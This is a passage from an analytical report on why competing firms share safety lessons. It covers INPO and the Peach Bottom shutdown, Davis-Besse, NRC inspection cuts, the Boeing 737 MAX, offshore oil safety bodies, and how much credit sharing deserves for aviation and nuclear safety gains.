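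On March 24, 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room (*Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). A week later it ordered the one reactor that was running to shut down within 36 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that on at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant had been asleep at once.

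*Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that, according to the NRC, the sleeping had been going on for at least five months, so it had begun by about the time of INPO's October inspection, after which the rating went up. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, but its inspectors apparently did not find out what the crews did at night. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting inspector. The General Electric engineers found out because they were there shift after shift.

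### The letter to the board

After the shutdown, INPO formed a panel of five industry advisers at the chief executive's request. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without properly consulting the panel. Pate then told the board's nuclear committee that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that the company's basic approach had not changed and any improvements were unlikely to last.

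In September the company's executives told the NRC's commissioners that the problems lay mainly at the plant, not at headquarters. The commissioners did not accept this, and their chairman, Lando Zech, severely scolded the executives in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected the plant again that month and put it back in category 5. When another INPO team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

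At headquarters, that team had found that much of the information INPO circulated was going unused. More than 140 INPO event reports from before 1986 were still awaiting review or action. At the plant, inspectors had reopened 25 recommendations that the company had marked as complete. Two managers at headquarters said the right people would eventually get the information they needed, though it might take up to three years, and neither seemed concerned about the delay.

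In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. Pate called the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company handed them over. The records were a stack of interview notes seven inches thick, which nobody had analysed. Interviewees described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep, and said that operators played video games and had rubber band fights.

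In his letter of January 11, 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable for the failure. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL and the plant's other owners, and to make one available to the NRC's senior managers.

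The company forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29. It accepted full responsibility for its failures but maintained that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". Its president, John Austin, resigned on February 3, according to TMIA (2019). The oil spill commission reports that several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million for the company and smaller fines for 33 present or former operators. It said that all levels of plant management either knew or should have known what was happening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, after a shutdown that had cost the company about $250 million.

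### Could INPO have done it alone?

The NRC's notice and Pate's letter attribute the shutdown order to reports about the operators, which Pate says came from the General Electric engineers. The oil spill commission's claim that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the shutdown is therefore doubtful. The commission also writes that the case established INPO's power in the industry.

The standard account of INPO's authority is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As Reliabilityweb summarises it, the industry changed because its leaders believed that a disaster at one plant would seriously harm them all. The oil spill commission quotes Rees's view that operators united partly against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Rees found that each operator had behaved like an independent barony before Three Mile Island.

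This explains why other companies' executives were willing to press Philadelphia Electric so hard, but not why it should have listened. For more than two years before the shutdown, INPO told the company's leaders what was wrong at Peach Bottom, and the plant's INPO rating went from 5 to 4 while operators were sleeping on duty. Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to active chief executives and tough private criticism, not to federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. But Philadelphia Electric's leadership changed only after the company had faced all three.

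INPO might have got results sooner by going to the board earlier. Pate's history mentions no contact with the board before a briefing in August 1987, which the board committee requested. The oil spill commission says that a rating of 5 now triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5.

The NRC's ordinary powers had not worked either. It had criticised the company's management and fined the company, and like INPO it did not know about the sleeping until someone told it. A shutdown order, which cost the company money every day the plant stayed closed, finally worked. INPO used the shutdown to press for changes at headquarters, because it feared the company could get NRC approval to restart without making them.

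Philadelphia Electric was unusually stubborn, so we can't judge from it alone how much peer pressure achieves with more willing companies. Most plants have probably improved without anyone threatening to close them, though after 1988 every chief executive knew what had happened at Philadelphia Electric. But a voluntary system is most needed where managers resist it, and when they did, INPO depended on the NRC.

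The oil spill commission describes a case of electric utilities policing themselves without federal regulation. The utilities had opposed rules for coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired plants, and federal regulators let them follow a voluntary plan instead. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The comparison with INPO is imperfect because a voluntary plan is not the same as peer inspection, but the companies were in the same business as INPO's members.

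### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

At Peach Bottom, INPO identified a badly managed plant but could not get its owner to act. Davis-Besse, where the precursor to Three Mile Island had occurred in 1977, exposed a different weakness. The plant was an INPO member, and INPO inspected it regularly, yet in 2002 workers there discovered that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

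INPO had not given the plant a 5, its lowest rating, in the years before the discovery. It reported in 2007 that no plant had received one for over a decade. A 5 means that the safety margin is substantially reduced, as it plainly was in a reactor with a badly corroded lid. The NRC, which normally stations its own inspectors at each plant, had not prevented the damage either.

In a system built on ratings, missing a problem is more serious than a company resisting fixing one. If INPO does not report a danger to chief executives, they cannot press another chief executive about it, and an insurer that relies on the rating will charge too little.

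After its 2002 report on the corrosion and the plant's safety culture, INPO made two lasting changes to its inspections. From 2003, specialist teams visited pressurized water reactors to check how operators inspected for corrosion and responded to small leaks. The industry published eight principles of safety culture in November 2004, and INPO added them to its inspection standards in May 2005. Inspectors now examine safety culture in every evaluation and discuss it with the chief executive at the closing meeting.

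The specialist visits are the easier change to judge. An inspector can check whether a plant followed up a leak, and in 2007 INPO reported that plants were finding damage before it led to leaks. Attitudes are harder to assess in two weeks. INPO's inspectors had already raised concerns about the "culture" at Peach Bottom with its executives in 1984, 20 years before INPO adopted formal standards for culture.

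### Fewer federal inspections

In 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify reducing his own agency's inspections.

INPO probably asks more intrusive questions than the NRC, since its teams judge leadership and attitudes as well as compliance, but the NRC has spent more time at the plants. Before the latest cuts, the NRC's standard programme required 2,012 hours a year at each site. Twenty INPO inspectors working 40-hour weeks for two weeks would spend 1,600 hours on site, or 800 a year averaged over the two years between evaluations. Training reviews and specialist visits add to that.

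On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted to scale back its reactor oversight programme. Together with changes it made in 2025 and others it had proposed for security, this cuts standard inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. If the cut applies to the 2,012 hours, about 1,250 will remain. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), says security inspections are reduced by about 50 percent and calls the revisions the most substantial since the programme began in 2000.

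The agency argues that many inspections no longer find much. The CNN article *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, telling staff that programmes such as radiation protection and emergency planning were mature and produced few findings. Officials also said that the cuts would not affect the inspectors stationed at each plant. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying that the changes reflect the industry's high level of safety.

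It makes sense to spend less time where inspectors rarely find anything. But plants achieved this record while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting them, so it doesn't show how they would do if one of them inspected much less. An NRC employee told Nilsen that the agency's inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but thought that inspectors might overlook more.

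After the cuts, the NRC can still close a plant, and a worker's tip could still prompt it to act, as one did at Peach Bottom. But with fewer findings of its own, the agency will have less to compare with INPO's judgments and will depend more on INPO to warn it about a failing plant. The public will also depend on INPO, whose ratings it can't see. In a letter to Nieh on September 18, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight, and gave it 15 days to provide its reasons for each change.

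## Why competitors take part, and when they do not

No law requires an airline to join ASIAS or a utility to join INPO, yet nearly all have joined. They hand over records that could embarrass them and lend out staff they could use themselves. What a company stands to gain and lose can explain most of this behavior, though some executives no doubt also think it is the right thing to do.

### The incentive as an inequality

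A firm that has learned something from a near miss has a reason to tell its rivals when:

**p × L + G > C**

Here *p* is the chance that the lesson prevents an accident at a rival, and *L* is the loss that accident would cause the disclosing firm. *G* is the value of the lessons the firm expects to get in return. *C* is the cost of disclosure, which includes staff time, legal risk, bad publicity and any advantage the firm gives away.

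Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with four reactors finds a fault in a valve. Its report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a serious accident at someone else's plant. Such an accident would cost the company $3 billion through liability charges, forced shutdowns and new safety rules. In return, other operators' reports give it a 1 in 100 chance of avoiding an emergency shutdown that would cost $10 million.

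Other airlines' reports give an airline a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding a $150 million accident of its own. An airline that reports a confusing approach procedure might have the same chance of preventing a rival's crash, which would cost the reporting airline $200 million in lost bookings.

| | Reactor operator | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| p × L | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| G | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $50,000 |
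| Net gain from sharing | $350,000 | $120,000 |

In this example the operator would share even if it learned nothing in return, but the airline would share only if its rivals did too. If the cost of disclosure rose to $1 million, perhaps because a report would help the other side in a lawsuit, neither company would share.

G counts only if a firm that withholds its own lessons would stop receiving other firms' lessons. The inequality also depends on managers' beliefs about *p*, which may be wrong. It leaves out the benefit to passengers and people living near nuclear plants, so a lesson that would save many lives can still fail to satisfy it.

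### What one nuclear accident costs the other operators

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies can owe the public after an accident, and makes them share the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large reactors, 95 in total, split the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. They can owe at most about $158 million per reactor for each accident, or $165.9 million with a surcharge, with no more than $24.7 million per reactor due in any one year. A company with four reactors could therefore owe $632 million before the surcharge, spread over more than six years, for an accident at another company's plant.

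Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes that this made the plants "effective insurers of each other" and that the industry set up INPO when it realised this after Three Mile Island. But the owners have never had to pay the charge. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which was well within the private coverage. Today, even an accident that did $2 billion of damage would cost the owners only about $16 million per reactor. The current amounts also don't show what executives feared in 1979.

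Clean-up insurance also ties operators together financially. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site to stabilise and clean up the plant after an accident, and the only provider is NEIL, the operators' mutual insurer. One member's clean-up would therefore draw on money all the members had paid in.

The larger losses probably come from the reaction of the public and the government. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades. An accident abroad can do similar damage. Camacho writes that Fukushima in 2011 halted the nuclear revival many had expected in the United States and spurred Germany to close its plants. Michael Morris of American Electric Power told Claims Journal that "we sink or swim together".

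Other conditions in the American nuclear industry also favoured sharing. Its plants use a small number of designs, so a lesson from one has a fair chance of applying at another. Disclosure carried little commercial risk in 1979 because most utilities sold power in their own territories and could not win customers from a utility that admitted a problem. Some states later opened their markets to competition.

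Membership pays for itself fairly easily. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then running. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Membership would therefore roughly cover its cost if it prevented one shutdown per reactor about every ten years.

### What airlines stand to lose

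Airlines also share a fate because people fear flying, though this is harder to measure. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, four in five Americans were unwilling to fly in the 1950s, when major accidents happened 14 or 15 times a year. The oil spill commission notes that Boeing needed to improve both the safety record and public attitudes toward flying in order to sell more airliners. It also claims that distrust of any one airline hurts the whole industry, but it gives no figures for bookings after a crash.

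An airline could instead gain from a rival's crash, because passengers who are afraid of one airline can fly with another. The norm against using safety as a selling point helps limit this gain. If airlines advertised their safety records, they could use a rival's accident to win customers, and *L* could turn negative.

Airlines probably have more to gain from what they learn. They fly the same few types of aircraft into the same airports, so another airline's near miss is often one they could have had. ASIAS fits this explanation well, since it gives members studies and benchmarks they could not produce alone.

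### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing helped score fixes in CAST alongside Airbus, but it withheld information from airlines about a hazard in an aircraft it was selling them. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

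The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what happened when that sensor gave false readings. In October 2018 they set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the control MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

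The flight to Jakarta was a precursor event, but its lesson did not reach even the next crew to fly the aircraft. Boeing also knew things that neither crew could have known. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, found that Boeing had "withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers, and 737 MAX pilots" (quoted by ASIS International). Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. According to Business Jet Traveler, Boeing also failed to disclose that an alert about disagreement between the two sensors did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS activating by mistake, while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share that result, which the committee considered a strong argument for creating one.

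JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production timeline. Boeing also aimed to design the MAX so that pilots would need no more than a limited category of training called Level B. Airlines pay for training, so telling them more about MCAS could have made the aircraft harder to sell if it led to more training.

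Even so, Boeing should have disclosed the hazard on purely commercial grounds. Any accident would involve its own product, so it would bear much of the loss. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, puts Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, with its best-selling jet grounded. If disclosure had a 5 percent chance of preventing a $10 billion loss, it would have been worth $500 million to Boeing, enough to pay for a lot of training. Boeing most likely didn't disclose the hazard because managers thought the chance of an accident was close to zero. The House report lists faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond among the causes, and a company that trusted those assumptions would have expected disclosure to bring a definite cost now and hardly any benefit later.

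The shared fate that leads airlines to cooperate is also weaker between aircraft makers. When regulators ground one company's model, airlines still need aircraft, and its rival is the obvious alternative supplier. Boeing and Airbus can work together on hazards that affect everyone's aircraft, such as terrain. Sharing information about a flaw in one company's newest model is harder, because airlines could also use it to decide whether to buy that model.

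### An INPO for oil

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated urged the oil industry to create a safety institute modeled on INPO.

Oil companies had much of the incentive they needed to cooperate on safety. The accident hurt even companies that had no part in it, because the government imposed a moratorium on drilling and, according to early reports, insurance premiums rose by 15 to 25 percent in shallow water and up to 50 percent for deepwater rigs. The industry could also afford an institute. The commission noted that the government could make membership a condition of access to the oil, which lies under federal waters.

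But the commission gave several reasons why the INPO model would need changing:

- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Drillers keep moving to new locations with new technology, which makes a lesson from one well less likely to apply to the next.
- The industry ranges from global oil companies to small independents, and all of them rely on contractors. The commission acknowledged that nuclear operators had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island.
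- Executives wanted assurance that working together on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. The Oil & Gas Journal thought this worry was less intense for regulated utilities.
- Companies compete on drilling technology, and the head of the federal offshore regulator warned that inspections by a shared body might expose it.

Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary". He also suggested that the industry could not copy all of INPO.

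The commission also insisted that the new institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied against regulation. Industry officials had told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". API was unhappy with the commission's report. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) quotes an API director who accused the report of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". The complaint may have been fair, but nuclear executives had assumed that the public would judge them all by one accident, fairly or not.

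Unlike reactor owners, oil companies also did not have to help pay for a competitor's accident. Federal law capped a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs, with exceptions such as gross negligence. People proposed mutual insurance funds after the spill, but Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by the end of 2010.

### What the oil industry built

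The offshore oil and gas industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, which accredits auditors, collects safety measures from its members and publishes guidance. ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, reported that the American Petroleum Institute would run the center through its separately funded standards and certification arm. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for an independent body with no advocacy role, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). The center's director replied that the center had already carried out several of the recommendations and was sharing its work with non-members.

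Companies do not have to join the center to drill. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) put its members' share of offshore production at about 60 percent, and World Oil (2022) put their share of working hours at about 75 percent. Chief executives pressure one another through INPO but not through the center. The center's link to API saves on administration, and a cut in fees brought in smaller companies. But every offshore company can use the center's reports, so a company gives up little by staying out. This openness is probably good for safety, but it makes *G* a poor reason to join.

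The federal regulator also funded SafeOCS, a reporting scheme modelled on NASA's ASRS. By July 2022 the companies sending it incident data accounted for 92 percent of offshore production but were still a small share of all the companies involved. Workers rarely reported to it directly. They lacked the legal protection that pilots have, and the National Academies thought the industry's fear of lawsuits had prevented the kind of sharing seen in aviation and nuclear power.

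Companies got further with equipment for stopping a spill. Four of the five largest oil companies committed $1 billion to a joint system for containing blown-out wells, and a second group formed around equipment used at Deepwater Horizon. This kind of cooperation is easier because nobody has to admit a mistake. It also helps companies get drilling permits, since the regulator accepts either group as providing the required response capability.

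### Reactor start-ups outside INPO

INPO is now having trouble recruiting in its own industry. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The supplier programme is separate from INPO's membership for operators, which still includes every American utility with a nuclear plant.

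Of the other eight companies, only Aalo Atomics explained its position at any length. Its adviser, Jimmy Glotfelty, said it was "too early" to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors, and that adapting INPO's model to them raised questions. In the meantime, Aalo would use INPO's best practices. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Deep Fission and Last Energy indicated they might join an INPO programme but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

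Scott Morris, the former NRC official, said that start-ups are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly help them do it. Newcomers have not seen INPO make plants more reliable, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape.

INPO's Jeff Place replied that the whole industry was at risk if it did not "come together in whole", and that costs fall when plants help one another improve. He also disputed that newcomers were staying away. The supplier programme had 11 companies, another seven had signed nondisclosure agreements with INPO, and INPO was in early talks with five more. He said these companies together made up most of the front-runners in new nuclear power. Place accepted that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors and said it was inviting newcomers onto a committee that would help shape its work.

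The inequality explains much of the start-ups' hesitation. Many have not yet built a reactor, so they have no operating experience to contribute and no running plant that a rival's accident could close. The pilot programme was also moving quickly to meet a White House goal of sustaining fission reactions by July 4, 2026.

The liability rules also give owners of the smallest reactors less reason to care about one another's safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that a reactor under 100 megawatts is exempt from the shared charge. Its owner buys at most $74 million of liability insurance under current rules, and the federal government covers further damage up to a limit of $560 million. But the exemption can't be decisive, because NuScale Power, whose 77-megawatt reactors fall below the threshold, is in INPO's supplier programme.

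An accident at a start-up could hurt established operators more than an accident at one of their plants could hurt the start-up, because established operators own dozens of working plants that frightened voters could turn against. This helps explain INPO's eagerness. Devanney, however, says that large utilities control INPO and are "not inclined to welcome new competition". None of the nine companies gave Camacho this as a reason, and the invitation to join the committee is some evidence against it. Still, a start-up might reasonably wonder whether an institute run by its competitors would write standards that suited their reactors better than its own.

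Nuclear start-ups may become more willing to take part as they begin to build reactors. Insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, and companies that plan to run their own plants are already asking INPO for help with training.

### The conditions for sharing

These cases differ in too many ways to show which conditions are indispensable, particularly since the nuclear operators of 1979 met most of them at once. They do suggest that rivals are more likely to share safety lessons when:

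- An accident at one firm hurts the others more than it helps them. This was clearest for nuclear operators and weakest between Boeing and Airbus.
- The firms use similar enough equipment that one firm's lesson is useful to another. Airlines do, but offshore drillers often don't.
- Firms that contribute get something that firms outside do not.
- A firm can describe a hazard without revealing what it competes on. Boeing could not easily separate the two, and oil companies feared that they couldn't either.
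- Reporting a mistake does not expose the firm or its staff to punishment, lawsuits or antitrust claims that cost more than the lesson is worth.
- The body that handles the information does not also lobby for the industry, and newcomers can trust it not to favour established members.
- Managers believe that a serious accident could happen, and they already have a business to lose. Three Mile Island convinced utility executives, whereas Boeing's managers seem to have trusted their assumptions about pilots.
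- A regulator, insurer or customer makes it expensive to stay out. Nuclear operators could lose their insurance, but an oil company can drill without joining the Center for Offshore Safety.

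## What sharing has done for safety: the measured results

American airlines and nuclear plants both became much safer after rivals began to share safety information. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from sharing, because in both industries regulators also wrote new rules, companies bought better equipment and crews got more training during the same years.

### What the 83 percent figure measures

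The FAA reports that fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. Fatality risk is the chance that a person on a randomly chosen flight dies in an accident. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a presentation from the United Nations aviation agency, gives the formula that CAST uses:

**fatality risk = sum, over all accidents, of the share of people aboard who died ÷ number of flights**

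A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, whether the aircraft carried 20 people or 300. A crash that kills 15 people out of 150 counts as 0.1. This is sensible, because a flight's safety has little to do with how many of its seats were full.

CAST's data for 1987 to 2000 includes 77 accidents that killed someone aboard or destroyed the aircraft, over about 118 million flights. Together they are equivalent to losing 43.9 aircraft with everyone aboard, or one for every 2.7 million flights. An 83 percent cut from that average would be one for every 16 million. The FAA measured the cut from 1998, not from this average, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

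CAST excludes security events, so it does not count the four airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001, although they fall within the decade. It also excludes injuries. Matthews wrote in AeroSafety World that turbulence caused the largest share of serious injuries, especially among flight attendants, and that CAST's projects appeared to have reduced turbulence accidents. But turbulence made up only 0.03 of the 43.9, so even eliminating turbulence accidents would hardly change the fatality risk.

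Other measures give different results. In *Measure for Measure*, the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett (2007) pointed out that there was no consensus on how to measure the risk of flying. Newspapers had counted fatal accidents per departure or per flight hour, and Boeing had long counted destroyed aircraft. The FAA also reported in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years.

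CAST's estimate of 73 percent can't show that its fixes worked, because it is based on experts' judgments of what each fix would prevent. The 83 percent figure is better evidence that flying became safer, but it doesn't show why.

### Dividing the credit in aviation

The FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as CAST, but it does not say how much each contributed.

The airlines began pooling their data in ASIAS only in October 2007, when the decade was nearly over, so the 83 percent fall is not evidence that pooling near misses saves lives. It could be evidence for CAST's earlier work, in which rivals studied published accident reports and agreed on fixes, though CAST had completed only 40 of its 65 projects by October 2007.

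Individual airlines were also collecting reports from their own employees by then. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) credits such programmes with contributing significantly to the safety record. That is plausible, but an airline can learn from its own employees' reports without sharing them with competitors.

The starting date probably inflates the figure too. CAST began after an unusual cluster of crashes. Accident rates vary widely by chance from year to year, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat after such a bad period even if nobody had done anything. If the FAA's 1998 rate is an average over several years, as in ICAO's chart of the trend, it would include the cluster.

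Worldwide figures give a rough idea of what might have happened without CAST. According to MIT News, Barnett found one passenger death for every 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 and one for every 2.7 million in 1998–2007, so the risk fell by about half. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes a later analysis that found one death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk has fallen by about 7 percent a year, and the decline began long before CAST.

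If US risk had followed the world trend, it would have fallen by about 50 percent in the decade instead of 83 percent. It ended at roughly a third of the level expected from that trend, and CAST may deserve some credit for the difference. The comparison is crude, because Barnett counted deaths per boarding and CAST counts aircraft per flight. It could also understate CAST's effect, since other countries adopted some of CAST's fixes. China alone committed to 27 of them.

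Comparing countries or airlines that adopted the same fix at different times would be more informative. If the accidents that the fix was meant to prevent fell first among the early adopters, CAST would have a stronger claim. Terrain warning systems would be difficult to test this way within the United States because the FAA required every airline to install them by the same deadline.

A single crash can now change the measure a lot. Everyone aboard the airliner died in the January 2025 collision near Reagan National, so the accident counts as 1. In a year with as many flights as the 1987–2000 average, that one accident would raise the risk from zero to about a third of the average for those years.

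### The nuclear record since Three Mile Island

Counting accidents like Three Mile Island can't show how safe nuclear plants are, because the United States has not had another. About 100 reactors have run for more than 40 years since that accident, or roughly 4,000 reactor-years, but that record alone can't rule out a risk that most people would find unacceptable. If each reactor had a 3 in 4,000 chance of such an accident every year, today's 95 reactors would have one about every 14 years on average, yet there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 4,000 reactor-years.

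Researchers therefore rely on milder events. The table combines figures from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* with capacity factors from Reliabilityweb. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates as a share of what it would generate if it always ran at full power. "Significant events" are those with serious safety implications, such as degraded safety equipment or a shutdown with complications.

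| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant events per reactor | Almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, all reactors | Over 500 (1985) | About 50 (2007) |
| Total radiation dose to workers | 1985 level | Less than 20 percent of the 1985 level (2007) |
| Capacity factor | 48 percent (1971) | 90 percent on average (decade to about 2011) |

An automatic shutdown, or scram, usually means that something has gone wrong, even though the safety system has worked as designed. The sudden stop also stresses equipment, which can cause further failures. Capacity factor mainly measures productivity. A plant could raise it by postponing maintenance, although the fall in shutdowns suggests that the industry did not raise it this way.

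The NRC's series begins in 1985, six years after INPO's founding. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) covers the earlier years. It examines 5,349 periods of operation between shutdowns at 47 plants that were running by 1976. The average period lasted 26 days in 1976–1979, 33 days in 1980–1985 and 53 days in 1986–1991.

They then estimated each plant's risk of an unplanned shutdown, adjusting for factors such as the time since it last refuelled. Most of the reduction came after 1985, and most of it was at plants that had been among the worst before Three Mile Island. Most plants with a low or moderate risk did not improve significantly.

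We would expect this if INPO's pressure on poor performers worked. But the NRC was also pressuring them, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. David and colleagues describe the changes as "NRC-led". Some of the worst plants may also have had bad luck in the 1970s.

The growth in training is just as hard to attribute, because the NRC required more training and INPO inspected and accredited it. In the decade after the accident, training staff grew eightfold. The industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, while the number of plants grew by only two-thirds.

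Another explanation is probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to work out what could fail, how likely that is and what would follow. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business* describes a 2019 study by Blanco, Caro and Corbett of more than 25,000 safety incidents from 1985 to 1998. Monthly incidents fell by 12 percent after plants adopted these assessments, and by 27 percent at plants that did so before the NRC required them. Repeat failures fell from 4.5 percent of monthly incidents to 1.8 percent.

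An effect of this size could explain only a small part of the industry's improvement. It also isn't entirely separate from the effect of sharing, since plants can use the industry's pooled failure rates in their assessments.

In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gives INPO only part of the credit. It also credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong independent regulator and the NRC's focus on the most important risks.

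### A computer model of INPO

*The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), an MIT master's thesis, is the work that deals most directly with INPO's effect. Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility, so that changing the flow of information could change how the simulated plant performed.

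Camacho reports that, in a model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model can show how lessons from other plants might improve reliability, and whether the effect would take months or years to appear. But its results depend on the modeller's assumptions about how well plants learn, so it does not measure how many shutdowns INPO prevented at real plants.

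### When plant owners became rivals

Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested how the sale of reactors affected safety using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at sold reactors with the change at the others. If events fell from 2 a year to 1 at the sold reactors and from 2 to 1.2 at the others, only the extra fall of 0.2 would be attributed to the sales, because the industry as a whole was improving. The unsold reactors serve as a comparison group, which studies of INPO lack.

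Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. An earlier version of the study, in her dissertation *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives these estimates:

| Measure | Estimated effect of the sale |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and other sudden power changes | 17 percent fewer |
| Fires | 46 percent fewer |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | 35 percent fewer |
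| Total radiation dose to workers | 25 percent lower |
| Average dose per worker | 18 percent lower |

The estimates are imprecise, so the true effects could be much smaller, but the data rule out even a moderate increase in the number of events. The result was stronger after Hausman adjusted for the sold reactors running more of the time, which gave them more opportunities to go wrong. Before the sales, the two groups had similar safety records and were improving at similar rates.

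The likely reason is that an owner selling power at market prices loses a lot of money whenever a reactor shuts down, since a reactor costs little to run once it is built. A regulated utility could often pass some of that loss on to its customers. Much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also makes a reactor safer.

Hausman's study is good evidence that competition between owners did not make nuclear plants more dangerous, but only indirect evidence about sharing. INPO covered both groups, so comparing them can't reveal INPO's effect, and Hausman did not measure whether owners became less open with one another. Some buyers owned many reactors and could move expertise within the company. Entergy, for example, flew a specialist and his equipment from one of its reactors to another to fix a generator.

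The result may not hold in industries where safety problems don't interrupt sales. Electricity is also the same whether it comes from a safe reactor or a dangerous one, so a reactor owner who admits a fault is unlikely to lose customers over it, while an airline or aircraft maker might.

### Reading a rising number of reports

The number of reports a programme receives depends both on how many problems there are and on how willing people are to report them.

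Suppose an airline's pilots make 1,000 minor altitude errors in one year and report 200 of them. The next year they send in 300 reports. Any of these could have happened:

| | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 20 percent | 200 |
| Second year, more danger | 1,500 | 20 percent | 300 |
| Second year, more candour | 1,000 | 30 percent | 300 |
| Second year, less danger and much more candour | 750 | 40 percent | 300 |

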